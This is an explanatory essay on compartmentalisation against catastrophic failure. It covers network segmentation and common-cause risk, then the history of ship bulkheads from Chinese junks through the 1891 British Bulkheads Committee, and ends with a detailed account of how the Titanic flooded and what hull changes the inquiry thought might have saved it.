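# Compartmentalisation against catastrophic failure, from ship bulkheads to software isolation

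## What compartments do and how they fail

Compartmentalisation is the practice of dividing a system into parts so that a failure in one part does not destroy the whole. Shipbuilders divide hulls with watertight walls, architects divide buildings with fire-resistant walls, and network operators divide networks with filters that block most traffic. Software engineers create compartments inside a single machine to contain web browsers and, more recently, AI agents. In every case the designer assumes that something will eventually go wrong and tries to limit the damage.

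### Terms

A *compartment* is a part of a system, such as one hold of a cargo ship, whose boundaries are meant to keep a failure inside. A *boundary* is whatever separates two compartments, such as a steel bulkhead between holds, a fire wall between shops, a filter between networks, or a limit that an operating system sets on a program. Network engineers call their compartments "segments" or "zones". The 2022 nuclear safety and security glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "computer security zone" as a group of systems with common boundaries and one common level of protection.

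An *opening* is a deliberate way through a boundary, such as a door in a bulkhead, a hole for a cable, a network connection or the interface through which one program calls another. Designers can reduce the number of openings and guard them better, but they cannot remove them all, because people, power, goods and information have to pass between the parts of a working system. For example, a ship's crew must be able to reach the engines, and a program must exchange data with something outside it to be useful.

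*Propagation* is the spread of a failure from one compartment to another, as when smoke from a kitchen fire passes under a door into the hall. Security engineers call an intruder's spread through a computer network lateral movement, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises defenders to impede it to limit the damage. *Design damage* is the largest breach that a system's builders meant it to survive. A ship that stays afloat with any two neighbouring compartments flooded, but not with three, has a design damage of two compartments. A *common cause* is one event that defeats several compartments or boundaries at once, such as an earthquake that cracks every fire wall in a building.

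*Coupling* is the degree to which one part of a system depends on another or is quickly affected by changes in it. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call a system tightly coupled when a change in one part can rapidly alter many others, and loosely coupled when the links are few or slack enough to absorb a failure. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, contrasts a dam with a university. When one component of a dam fails, nobody can isolate it, and others then fail. When a university teacher falls ill, the university finds a substitute or students take their courses in another order.

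The boundaries between compartments need not be physical. The designers of air traffic control divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and tightly limited how one controller hands an aircraft to the next. Wide spacing between aircraft leaves time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues argue that the system is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, in reply to researchers who had cited it as a tightly coupled system that people nevertheless run safely. The history supports their argument, since according to *Accidents, Normal* the coupling was tighter until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible.

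Three more terms come from computing. *Least privilege* is the rule that each part gets only the access its task requires, so a program that prints invoices can read invoices but not the payroll. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits the files, networks and system functions a program can reach. A phone may run a game in a sandbox, for example, so that the game cannot read the owner's messages. A *control network* consists of the computers and links that operate physical equipment, such as the pumps and valves of a waterworks. It is distinct from the office network, which carries email and bills.

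Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, define the compartmentalisation of a program as a policy that separates it into two or more domains with different permissions, together with the enforcement of that policy while the program runs. They distinguish a sandbox, which protects the rest of the system from an untrusted part, from a "safebox", which protects one trusted part, such as the store of encryption keys, from everything else. When neither of two parts is trusted with access to the other, the boundary has to protect both, as a bulkhead does. Developers who set permissions by hand make errors by granting too few, which stops the part from working, or too many, which gives more access to an intruder who captures it. Lefeuvre and colleagues reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 production systems, and found that the production systems still rely largely on manual separation.

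### Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth

Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth often appear alongside compartments, and people easily confuse them. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) lists segmentation, redundancy and diversity as three separate techniques out of fourteen, and puts defence in depth under another, coordinated protection.

*Redundancy* means having a spare that can do the same job, such as a hospital's second generator. It keeps a function going after a failure, whereas a compartment limits how far the failure spreads. If both generators are in the same basement, one flood can disable both. A wall between them may keep one running, and NIST accordingly defines redundancy as providing "multiple protected instances" of critical resources. Compartments without spares can contain a failure but can't replace what it disables, so a ship whose only pump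 is in the flooded hold may stay afloat without a working pump.

Dulac and colleagues rate redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. Like Perrow, they hold that spares and added safety devices make a system more complex and can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded from such cases that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues disagree, arguing that he considered only redundancy as an engineering remedy and overlooked others, such as decoupling, that can make a system simpler. Their argument favours compartments, though a boundary with many openings, each with its own door or check, brings back some of the complexity.

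*Diversity* means building parts differently so that they do not share a weakness. The IAEA gives the example of a protective system that trips on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit. A defect in the pressure sensors then leaves the temperature sensors working. The parts may also come from different manufacturers or design teams. Diversity by itself does not confine a failure, but without it a set of boundaries can be weaker than it looks. For example, if ten network segments sit behind ten filters of the same make, one flaw in that make opens all ten.

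*Defence in depth* puts barriers in series, one behind another, as a bank does with a locked door, a guard and a vault. For nuclear plants, the IAEA describes five consecutive levels: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it, protecting the reactor core, containing a severe accident and reducing the harm from any release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense in depth* explains that the idea is never to depend on one layer alone, however robust. Compartments, by contrast, stand side by side. If three barriers in series each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, only one attack in a thousand gets through, but it reaches everything behind them. If the system were instead divided into three equal compartments with perfect walls, every attack would get through, but only to a third of the system.

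### Four ways to lose a divided system

A breach may be larger than the designers allowed for, as when an iceberg opened more of the Titanic's compartments than the ship could survive losing. A ship that floats with two compartments flooded may sink with three, so a little more damage can turn a partial loss into a total one. In its lessons from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the IAEA calls this a "cliff edge effect" and recommends margins against it, while conceding that nobody can exclude accidents worse than those the designers considered.

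Failure can also pass through an opening that somebody should have closed. A fire door propped open with a chair lets fire through, however strong the wall around it is. The problem is harder in software because many openings have to stay in use during an attack, so everything that passes through them must be checked. Lefeuvre and colleagues treat the validation of these flows as a key problem in compartmentalisation. Poor checks let an intruder get past a boundary without breaking it, by creating what programmers call a confused deputy. This is a compartment with wide access that accepts a request from one with little access and does something the sender had no right to do.

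Compartments may also share a hidden dependency. Ten shops separated by fire walls all lose power if their shared switchboard fails, and ten network segments all become unusable if the server that checks their passwords fails. No damage crosses a boundary, so a plan of the boundaries does not show the risk. Such dependencies often arise from efforts to economise. The chemical plants that *Accidents, Normal* describes save fuel by using waste heat from one stage of the process to warm another, but the second stage cannot run normally when the first stops.

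Finally, a common cause may defeat several boundaries at once, as when a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned the cables of several safety systems. A stolen administrator password can do the same to a network if it gives control of every filter. The IAEA's list of possible causes includes design deficiencies, manufacturing defects, errors in operation and maintenance, and natural phenomena. The NRC concludes from operating experience and risk studies at commercial nuclear plants that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, since they can defeat redundancy.

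The IAEA's definition of a common-cause failure is broad enough to include the shared switchboard as well. It is still useful to distinguish a shared dependency from an event that opens many boundaries, because the remedies differ. A shared dependency calls for separate supplies, or at least for compartments that can run for a while without the shared supply. Designers need to put distance between boundaries, or use different kinds, to protect against an event that would open many of them.

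### Ten segments of 100 machines

Suppose that a company cuts a network of 1,000 machines into ten segments of 100, and that an intruder breaches one of them. Each of the other nine falls with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such breaches, is

100 + (9 × 0.1 × 100) = 190 machines.

The company would lose the whole network only if it lost all nine remaining segments in the same incident. The chance of that is 0.1 to the ninth power, or one in a billion.

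Now add a 5% chance that one cause opens every boundary, say a flaw common to all the filters. In the other 95% of breaches the earlier figures apply, so the expected loss becomes

(0.95 × 190) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 230.5 machines.

| Result of one breach | Independent spread only | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 190 machines | about 230 machines |
| Chance of losing 300 machines or fewer | 94.7% | 90.0% |
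| Chance of losing 500 machines or more | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | one in a billion | about one in 20 |

The average has risen by about a fifth, while total loss has become about fifty million times more likely. The average rises so little because it is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 machines adds 50 to that sum, the same as a certain loss of 50 machines. The two are very different for the company, because it can rebuild 200 lost machines with the help of the other 800 but may have nothing to rebuild from if it loses all of them. Over twenty breaches, each with a 5% chance of total loss, the chance of at least one total loss is about 64%.

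Inspecting the boundaries one at a time does not reveal the problem either. With the common cause included, any given segment falls in 14.5% of breaches (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05). An auditor who measured that rate correctly for each of the nine segments, but assumed they fail independently, would raise 0.145 to the ninth power and report a chance of total loss of about one in 35 million. The auditor would get the expected loss right, at 230.5 machines, but understate the chance of losing everything by a factor of well over a million. Reliability engineers therefore separately estimate the share of a part's failures that comes from a cause shared with other parts, which they call the beta factor. Here it is 0.05 divided by 0.145, or about a third.

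Risk analysts can avoid a misleading average by listing the scenarios separately instead of adding them up. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed defining risk as a "set of triplets". In the IAEA's version, each triplet contains a scenario, its probability and a measure of its consequence. In its glossary, the IAEA also accepts the expected value as a definition of risk, but warns that adding up widely different consequences is controversial and that the term "expectation value", though mathematically correct, is misleading. The average still shows that the division is well worth having even with the common cause, since an undivided network would lose all 1,000 machines in every breach.

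The 5% is invented, and a real figure would be the hardest of these numbers to get. Common-cause failures are so rare that in 1994 several countries began pooling their records of them from nuclear plants. The example also understates the risk in one respect, because a real intruder who takes a second segment can use it to attack a third. Whatever the exact figures, adding segments does not reduce the chance of losing everything to a common cause. If the company divided the same network into twenty segments of 50 and kept the other assumptions, the expected loss would fall to about 188 machines, but the chance of losing them all would remain 5%.

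## Ship bulkheads from Chinese junks to the British committee of 1891

A bulkhead is an upright wall inside a ship's hull. It may run across the ship or along it, and it can stiffen the hull, separate cargoes or hold back water. Chinese shipwrights were fitting bulkheads across their hulls by about the seventh century. British builders did not adopt them widely until the nineteenth century, after they had begun to build in iron. In 1891 a government committee worked out how closely bulkheads should be spaced in different kinds of ship.

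### Chinese hulls and their drainage holes

In 1973 workers reclaiming land at Rugao, in Jiangsu province, found a flat-bottomed river vessel about 17 metres long and less than 3 metres wide. Chinese researchers date it to around the reign of the Tang emperor Gaozong (649–683). The archaeologist Kimura, in *Principles in East Asian Shipbuilding Traditions*, counts eleven holds, while Science and Technology Daily's *Watertight Bulkhead Technology* (2022) gives nine. Two of the eleven are very small, which may explain the difference. Doorways connected some of the middle holds. The researchers who described the doorways still regard the compartments as watertight, but water that reached the doorsills would have run between the connected holds.

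A seagoing merchant ship of about 1277, which dredgers struck near the port of Quanzhou, has twelve bulkheads. Green (1997) describes how the builders made them in *Maritime Archaeology in the People's Republic of China*. They nailed planks about 8 centimetres thick edge to edge to form each bulkhead. They fixed it to the hull with iron brackets up to 55 centimetres long on one face, and nailed heavy half-frames on the other to keep it from shifting. They also placed the end-to-end joints of the main hull planking under the bulkheads, so the bulkheads were part of the ship's skeleton. They packed the seams with ramie, a plant fibre, and covered it with a putty of lime, tung oil and jute.

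Written evidence of bulkheads is older than the Quanzhou ship. Zhu Yu, whose father had supervised merchant shipping at Guangzhou, described hulls with bulkheads in a book of 1119. He wrote that crews could hardly mend a leak from inside, so they sent divers down to plug it from the outside. Marco Polo, who lived in China from 1275 to 1292, reported that the larger ships had thirteen holds. In his account, when a rock or a whale broke the planking, water ran to the bilge, the lowest part of the hull, where the sailors noticed it. They traced the leak, moved the goods out of the damaged hold and repaired the planks. The other holds stayed dry because water could not pass between them.

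Green says the belief in completely watertight holds began with Polo and that the wrecks contradict it. Green reports that every excavated Asian ship with bulkheads had limber holes, gaps at the foot of each bulkhead that let bilge water drain along the keel. Those in the Quanzhou ship are about 25 centimetres high and 9 wide. With a metre of water on one side and none on the other, a hole that size lets through roughly 60 litres a second, or more than 200 tonnes an hour. The drainage holes on a Song-dynasty ship at Ningbo measured only 3 by 4 centimetres and would have let through about 9 tonnes an hour, which a few people with buckets could bail out.

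Crews could have plugged the holes, and Kimura assumes they had some way to do so. Green points out that excavators found no plugs in any of the wrecks. This is limited evidence against plugging, because a ship whose crew plugged the holes in time was less likely to become a wreck. Some ships may not have had holes at all. Kimura lists a Song boat from the Dazhi river with eight bulkheads, in which excavators reported no holes. But Kimura also notes that Polo's story implies holes, because the leak reaches a common bilge. Most likely, the bulkheads slowed the water and stopped it only if somebody closed the holes. That would have been enough to save cargo from a small leak, which Kimura distinguishes from keeping a badly damaged ship afloat.

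Claims about who first built bulkheads often go beyond the archaeological evidence. Kimura cites Chinese scholars who put the invention at about 410, but they rely on texts, and nobody has fully examined the date. At Bắc Ninh in Vietnam, archaeologists have uncovered a pair of joined hulls that may be older than the Rugao ship, and VietNamNet reports that each has six compartments. An expert quoted in the Việt Nam News article *Bắc Ninh ancient boats date back about 1,800-1,600 years* thinks the hulls formed a floating platform, possibly for rituals. Walls in a dugout may also have served a purpose unrelated to leaks. Southeast Asian Archaeology (2026) describes logboats from another Vietnamese river in which crosspieces or bulkheads kept the widened hull in shape.

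### From Franklin's letter to iron walls

In a 1787 letter about mail ships, Benjamin Franklin proposed that, since they would carry no goods, their holds could "without inconvenience be divided into separate apartments, after the Chinese manner", with each one caulked tight. The absence of goods mattered because walls across a cargo hold get in the way of long or bulky freight and cost the owner money on every voyage.

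The first British trials used wood. Captain John Schank put watertight bulkheads in the Trial in about 1790, and Samuel Bentham, who had studied Chinese ships in Russia, used them in seven experimental vessels designed in 1794. Schank's ship came before Bentham's, and both men's ships came five centuries after Polo's book, but the Fujian Provincial People's Government credits Polo with bringing the technique to the West and Bentham with first using it there, in 1795. Kimura accepts that Chinese practice influenced some British designers but leaves open how direct the connection was.

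Charles Wye Williams, managing director of the City of Dublin Steam Packet Company, did the most to make bulkheads normal in British steamers. Hebert's *The Engineer's And Mechanic's Encyclopaedia* reprints his argument that a timber partition could not stay watertight, because the heat of the vessel shrank the planks until water ran between them. He was speaking of steamers, whose boilers dried the wood, so the caulked walls of a junk did not necessarily leak as badly. Iron plate did not shrink, and the builder of an iron ship could make a wall as tight as the hull. Williams said the idea came to him while he was building the iron steamer Garryowen for the river Shannon, and he mentioned having heard that Chinese trade barges used the same plan.

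Kimura quotes an 1867 writer who dated the Garryowen to 1833 or 1834. Grace's Guide's *Charles Wye Williams* lists the ship under 1835 as the first with iron bulkheads, but also reproduces an obituary in which Williams suggests them for an earlier steamer, the Aaron Manby.

Williams reasoned that a rock or a collision could easily make a hole that let in water faster than any crew could pump it out. He thought it hopeless to look for a device that would prevent this, and saw confining the water to the section where it entered as the only practical course. He recommended four bulkheads, making five compartments. The engine, boiler and coal filled the middle one, with a hold or cabin on either side and a smaller space at each end. Wooden ships needed extra work, because water could creep round the edge of an iron bulkhead through the gaps between the ship's ribs. Williams had shipwrights fill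 those gaps with solid timber for 18 inches on both sides of the bulkhead and pack the joints with hair-felt.

Williams then tested the plan on a new ship, the Royal Adelaide, in front of members of the British Association, a scientific society. Workers bored through the hull at the bow and let the first compartment fill. The bow sank six inches and the stern rose about two. After pumping it dry, they filled the next compartment, and the bow sank twelve inches. This showed that the ship could survive with one compartment flooded, but they did not test it with two, although a collision at a bulkhead would open the spaces on both sides of it. A ship sinks once it has lost more buoyancy than it had in reserve, even if some compartments are still dry, so Hebert was wrong to conclude that such a ship could sink only if water broke into all the sections at the same time.

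Another argument for iron bulkheads was that they could contain a fire. In an ordinary hull a fire soon spread from end to end, as had recently happened to the steamer Medway on the Thames. Its passengers crowded onto the part of the deck farthest from the flames until the crew ran the ship ashore. An iron bulkhead shut off the draught that fed a fire and gave the crew a safer place to fight it from. Hebert thought closing the hatches over the burning section might even put the fire out.

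The bulkheads of the Royal William and the Athlone cost £290 per vessel, according to Williams. This was not a large sum for a company that had started with £50,000 in capital and two steamers, yet Hebert complained that few other owners had followed its example. The £290 covered building the walls but not the money an owner lost every later year because the holds were shorter, a loss Franklin's mail ships would have avoided.

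### Two ships that tested the idea

HMS Birkenhead, an iron Royal Navy troopship, was built with watertight bulkheads. The navy then had openings cut in them so that soldiers could move around more easily. In 1852 she struck a rock off South Africa and broke up within half an hour, and several hundred people died. After she struck, the captain ordered the engines astern, which tore the hull further, so the openings were probably not the only reason she sank so fast.

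The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, went much further than Williams's five compartments. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it with a second skin inside the first and bulkheads running along the ship as well as across it. When a rock off Long Island ripped open the outer hull in 1862, the inner one held, as Brunel had intended, and the ship reached New York. Walker (1912), in *An Unsinkable Titanic*, called it the safest liner ever built and complained that builders had since dropped all but one of its protective features in favour of speed and luxury. Walker was arguing for reform within weeks of the Titanic's loss, and a single accident cannot prove so broad a claim. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure, for several reasons besides its structure, and few owners wanted to copy it.

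Lengthwise bulkheads can also make a ship unstable. If the sea enters on one side of the bulkhead and cannot cross to the other, the ship leans and may capsize, even though the same amount of water spread evenly across the hull would have left it upright. The committee of 1891 therefore counted a space divided lengthwise as one compartment unless the owner could show that flooding one side would not seriously reduce the ship's stability or put the edge of the deck under water. Otherwise the owner had to deliberately make openings in the bulkhead, fitted with valves, to let the water across.

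### Afloat with two compartments flooded

The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for merchant shipping, put its questions to the committee in March 1890. The committee found little definite information and spent about a year on its own experiments. The *Report of Bulkheads Committee*, reprinted by the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, starts from the Board's proposed standard that a ship should float in moderate weather with any two adjoining compartments open to the sea. In the previous section's terms, this is a design damage of two compartments, which covers a blow that lands on a bulkhead.

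The committee defined "float" by drawing a line round the ship's side, a little below the deck to which the bulkheads rose, and requiring that the water not come above it. Amidships the line was 3/100 of the hull's depth below that deck, and towards the ends the gap could narrow to 3/200. On a hull 30 feet deep this left about 11 inches amidships. That was a thin margin, because water that rises above the top of a bulkhead can spill into the next compartment. Walker later mocked the Board's standard, saying that it left the tops of the bulkheads practically level with the sea and gave a ship a chance of staying afloat only in smooth water.

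How far apart the walls could stand depended on the cargo, as a simple case shows. Imagine a box-shaped ship, and flood a stretch in the middle of it. The flooded part gives less support, so the whole ship settles until the rest can carry the weight:

new draught = old draught ÷ (1 − p × f)

Here the draught is the depth of hull under water, f is the flooded share of the ship's length, and p is the share of the flooded space that water can fill. Suppose a ship is 400 feet long and 30 feet deep, with a draught of 22 feet. The safety line is then at 29.1 feet, so p × f must not exceed 0.244. The committee assumed a cargo of coal, which leaves room for water in 40% of the space it occupies. With p at 0.4, up to 61% of the length can flood, or two holds of 122 feet each.

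An equal weight of pig iron takes up far less room and leaves more space for seawater. If p is 0.8, each of the two holds can be only 61 feet long. The committee's experiments with salt, iron and coal suggested the same, and it decided that spacing bulkheads for iron would make holds "too short for general trade". It therefore based its rules on coal and accepted that a ship with an equal weight of denser cargo would be less safe. In a real ship, the holds near the ends also have to be shorter than this formula gives, because flooding there tips the hull as well as lowering it in the water.

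The committee asked less of smaller ships because of the same arithmetic. A ship of the same proportions but 250 feet long could have holds no longer than 76 feet if it carried coal, or 38 feet if it carried iron. The committee stated that a vessel of any length could meet the two-compartment standard, but that small ones would lose too much of their commercial value. It took evidence from shipowners and shipbuilders on the shortest workable hold in each trade, then drew up a scale of six grades, aiming for what it called "a fair adjustment" between wasted cargo space and greater safety.

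| Grade | The ship must float with these flooded | Ships it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| First | Any two adjoining compartments | Seagoing passenger steamers of 425 feet or more; cross-Channel passenger and mail steamers of any length |
| Second | Any two adjoining in the front half, or any one in the rear half | Seagoing passenger steamers of 350 to 425 feet |
| Third | Any two adjoining among the front three, or any one elsewhere | Seagoing passenger steamers of 300 to 350 feet |
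| Fourth | The front two together, or any one elsewhere | Seagoing passenger steamers under 300 feet; sailing ships carrying more than 50 passengers, or many for their size |
| Fifth | Any one compartment | Other seagoing steamers of 300 feet or more; other sailing ships of 275 feet or more |
| Sixth | Any one compartment in the front half | Other seagoing steamers of 260 to 300 feet; other sailing ships of 225 to 275 feet |

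For smaller ships, the requirement covered less of the hull and was concentrated towards the bow, the part most likely to hit something. The scale did not cover cargo steamers under 260 feet. Steamers between Dover and Calais or Holyhead and Dublin had to meet the highest standard whatever their length. They mainly carried passengers and mail, so, like Franklin's packets, they gave up little by having short holds. For other passenger steamers, the committee based the level of protection on the needs of freight. Although the sea was no safer for passengers on a 340-foot ship, they had less protection than those on a 430-foot ship.

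The committee also set rules for doors. Each door should be workable from above the bulkhead deck, so that the crew could still operate it during a flood, and should have an indicator showing whether it was open. There were exceptions for certain double doors and for doors used only in port. The crew was to close all doors before leaving port and at least once every 24 hours at sea, record this in the log, and practise with the doors before each fire and boat drill. The daily closing showed that a door worked, but the crew could open it again afterwards.

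Coal caused particular trouble, because stokers had to bring it through the bulkheads during the voyage and loose lumps could stop a door from shutting. For these doorways the committee wanted double doors, with one closed before the other could open, or something equally safe. It refused to count a door as part of a watertight bulkhead if coal carried through it at sea could come to rest against it. It also asked for a second way out of every compartment where people lived or worked, so that closing the doors would not trap them.

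### Fewer lifeboats for better-divided ships

The Board's 1888 rules already rewarded owners for good bulkheads. Some ships had to carry boats or rafts beyond their basic set, but a ship that could float with any two compartments flooded needed only half of this extra capacity. The committee proposed excusing owners from all of it, and from other additional life-saving equipment, if they met the standard for their grade. For most grades, this standard was weaker than the two-compartment requirement, even though the exemption was larger.

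There was a reasonable case for the offer. Owners had been slow to adopt bulkheads voluntarily, and the saving on boats would make up for some of the cargo space they lost. Bulkheads protect the ship and everyone in it against collision, stranding and fire, whereas lifeboats help only if the crew can launch them, which is often difficult in bad weather. If an owner would pay for only one of the two, bulkheads were probably the better choice.

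People need the boats when the bulkheads have failed. Suppose that a ship with poor bulkheads sinks in half of all serious collisions, and that it has enough boats to save 900 of the 1,000 people aboard. The expected loss is 0.5 × 100, or 50 lives per collision. Now suppose that better bulkheads cut the chance of sinking to one in ten, but that the owner carries fewer boats in return, enough to save only 500. The expected loss is 0.1 × 500, also 50 lives. In this invented example, the exchange leaves the average loss unchanged, but the worst accident kills five times as many people. With the better bulkheads and the original number of boats, the expected loss would be 10 lives.

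## The Titanic and the rules for measuring subdivision

The Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912, on its first voyage, and about 1,500 people died. Its lifeboats had room for only about half the people aboard. Its builders had spaced the bulkheads so that it would float with any two compartments flooded, which was the highest standard of the 1891 committee. The British inquiry traced how the water spread from one compartment to the next and asked which changes to the hull would have kept the ship afloat. The disaster led to an international conference and the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Later versions have measured subdivision in two quite different ways.

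### Sixteen compartments

Fifteen bulkheads across the Titanic's hull divided it into sixteen compartments. According to Titanicology's *Practically Unsinkable*, the first two and the last six rose to D deck, while the seven in the middle stopped one deck lower, at E deck. The deck at the top of the bulkheads was not watertight. The ship had a double bottom, but unlike the Great Eastern's, its inner skin did not extend far up the sides.

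The builders, Harland & Wolff, had left some margin beyond the two flooded compartments that the ship was designed to survive. Edward Wilding, one of the firm's naval architects, calculated that it would have floated with any three of its four forward compartments flooded. The inquiry's advisers thought it would have floated even with all four flooded, according to the *Observations* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry. Titanicology, working from curves that Hackett and Bedford published in 1997, finds that the ship could survive the flooding of any three adjoining compartments, with three exceptions, one of which was the third hold together with the two boiler rooms behind it. heise online's *Current research reveals new details about the sinking of the Titanic* repeats the common statement that the ship could float with four compartments flooded, which was true of the first four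 but not of every group of four.

### Fourteen feet of water in ten minutes

The iceberg scraped along the starboard side and opened the six foremost compartments about 10 feet above the keel. From the bow backwards, these were the forepeak, three holds, boiler room 6 and boiler room 5. The damage to boiler room 5 was slight, and a leading stoker compared the leak to the flow from a deck hose. The other five filled quickly. The inquiry worked out the times below from survivors' evidence, mostly in its *Gradual Effect of the Damage*.

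| Time after the collision | State of the ship |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Water about 14 feet above the keel in the five forward compartments |
| 20 minutes | Mail room in the third hold afloat, with its floor 24 feet above the keel |
| 40 minutes | Water about 3 feet above E deck in the second hold |
| About 1 hour | Boiler room 6 full to the top of the bulkhead behind it; a bunker door bursts in boiler room 5 |
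| 1 hour 40 minutes | A little water in boiler room 4 and none farther back |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | The ship sinks |

These times are approximate. When Stettler and Thomas modelled the flooding by computer, they had trouble with the survivors' testimony and with estimating how much water each space could hold, according to a summary of their paper, *Flooding and structural forensic analysis of the sinking of the RMS Titanic*.

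Boiler room 6 was the fifth compartment, and its flooding made the loss certain. With all five full, the bow sank so low that water flowed over the bulkhead behind boiler room 6 into boiler room 5. The extra weight pulled the bow down further until water flowed over the next bulkhead too, and so on towards the stern. The bulkheads did not have to break for this. Wilding testified that they were strong enough to hold back water up to their tops, and that above that height their strength made no difference.

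The hole was surprisingly small. In the inquiry's *Testimony of Edward Wilding*, Wilding estimated that about 16,000 tons of water had entered in the first 40 minutes and worked back to the size of the opening. Water enters a hole at a speed of

v = √(2gh)

where h is the depth of the hole below the surface and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32 feet per second per second. At 25 feet down, the speed is 40 feet per second, and an opening of 12 square feet lets in almost 14 tons a second. The flow weakens as the water inside rises, and decks get in its way. With allowances for both, Wilding put the total opening at about 12 square feet. A continuous gash of that area, 200 feet long, would have been only three-quarters of an inch wide, so Wilding inferred a series of separate wounds. NIST reports that sonar mapping of the wreck later showed six thin tears with a total area of about 12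 square feet.

The pumps could not have kept up with the flooding. Wilding's figures imply an average inflow of 400 tons a minute. A simulation published at the end of 2025 gave a lower rate, between 138 and 243 tons a minute in the first hour, according to BGR's *The Titanic's Final Moments Have Been Recreated With Supercomputer Precision*. One of the ship's larger pumps could move 250 tons an hour. Even if all eight pumps had been that powerful, they would have removed only about 33 tons a minute.

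The spread of the damage mattered more than its area, because a single hole of 12 square feet in one hold would have flooded only that hold. In Deccan Herald's *First ever 3D scan of Titanic confirms details of sinking* (2025), the naval architect Simon Benson says that holes about the size of a piece of paper made the difference between sinking and floating. The 2025 simulation suggests that the ship would probably have survived a head-on collision, which would have flooded four compartments instead of six. Such a collision would also have crushed the bow, where many of the firemen had their quarters.

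### Changes that might have kept the ship afloat

The inquiry considered several changes to the hull in its *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation*. The effect of changing the bulkheads and the deck depended on whether boiler room 4 would also have filled. The table combines the inquiry's conclusions with Wilding's evidence.

| Change | If boiler room 4 stayed dry | If boiler room 4 also filled |
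|---|---|---|
| None | Sinks | Sinks |
| All bulkheads raised to D deck | Sinks | Sinks |
| Bulkhead behind boiler room 5 raised to C deck | Floats | Sinks, perhaps an hour later |
| Watertight deck on top of the bulkheads | Floats | Sinks, unless the bulkhead behind boiler room 4 also rises to D deck |

A watertight deck would have acted as a lid on each compartment. But people and cargo had to pass through it, so the builders would have needed a watertight shaft round every opening, rising as far as C deck. Wilding doubted that such shafts would hold, and said that water pressure would probably collapse one built round a hatch. The builders also could not easily have sealed the spiral stair to the firemen's quarters, because the Board of Trade would probably have refused to let them use the space. Raising a single bulkhead by two decks was a simpler remedy and involved fewer openings that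 could fail.

The inquiry's advisers also thought that lengthwise bulkheads would have saved the ship. It would have leaned to one side, but the crew could have corrected this by letting water into tanks on the other. Wilding was more cautious. When the commissioner, Lord Mersey, asked him about the Mauretania, a rival liner with coal bunkers along its sides, he said that flooding 300 to 400 feet of one side amidships would probably roll it over. The Titanic stayed nearly upright for most of the sinking, which made it easier to launch the boats. Lengthwise bulkheads might have made launching them harder if the crew had been slow to correct the lean.

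Wilding thought that extending the inner skin higher up the sides would have kept boiler room 4 dry, and probably boiler room 5. But flooding in boiler room 6 and everything in front of it was enough to sink the ship, so the inner skin would also have had to protect boiler room 6. Mersey left the choice between these designs for ships in general to a new Bulkhead Committee.

### The water in boiler room 4

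About an hour and a half after the collision, two men in boiler room 4 saw water coming up through the floor. Mersey thought the evidence of damage there "very doubtful". Wilding believed that the iceberg had touched the hull again as the ship turned. He told a 1915 hearing that if boiler room 4 was damaged, even bulkheads reaching the top of the funnels would not have saved the ship. For this reason, Mark Chirnside's *Would Higher Watertight Bulkheads Have Saved Titanic?* answers "probably not".

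Sam Halpern estimated the size of the leak in Titanicology's *Where Did That Water Come From?*. About 170 tons of water lay in the room 100 minutes after the collision. Halpern assumed that two pumps had already removed another 467 tons by running at full capacity for 70 minutes. That makes 637 tons in 100 minutes, or 3.7 cubic feet a second. The hole was about 35 feet below the surface, where water enters at 47 feet per second, so an opening of 11 square inches would be enough. A seam that parted by five-sixteenths of an inch over three feet would create an opening of that size. If the pumps had removed nothing, an opening of 3 square inches would be enough.

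Halpern also considered other explanations. Water might have spilled over the bulkhead from boiler room 5, but stewards first saw water on the stairs from E deck at about 12:45 a.m., which was probably too late to explain the flooding. Damage from below would have had to go through both layers of the double bottom, far behind the main damage. A small leak in the side therefore seems more likely than Mersey allowed.

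A leak of this size would not necessarily have sunk a ship with a higher bulkhead behind boiler room 5. By Halpern's figures, water entered at an average of 382 tons an hour and the two pumps could remove 400, while the engineers were trying to connect another. But the men saw the water rising while the pumps were supposedly running, and the inflow would have grown as the bow sank. Mersey and Chirnside both say the ship's survival would have depended on whether the pumps could control the leak, and these numbers are too close to settle that.

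After the disaster, the owners of the Titanic's sister ship, the Olympic, had the bulkhead between its boiler rooms 4 and 5 raised to the underside of B deck. In theory, the Olympic could then float with its first six compartments flooded. Chirnside points out that its bow would have been under water, with the sea over the front of the superstructure.

### The effect of open doors

The crew closed the watertight doors soon after the collision. About half an hour later they reopened those between the engine room and boiler room 4 and opened those behind the main engine room. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone closed them again. Each door could shut automatically once a little water came through it, although the engineers could have prevented this.

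The inquiry concluded that the ship would probably have floated "somewhat" longer if these doors had stayed open. Water reaching them would have run towards the stern instead of collecting near the bow, which would have kept the bow a little higher and slowed the flooding for a time. The inquiry gave no figure for the delay. It found that the doors had no appreciable effect on the sinking, but warned that they might be vital in other accidents. In a ship with only two compartments flooded, an open door could let water into a third and a fourth and sink a ship that would otherwise have stayed afloat.

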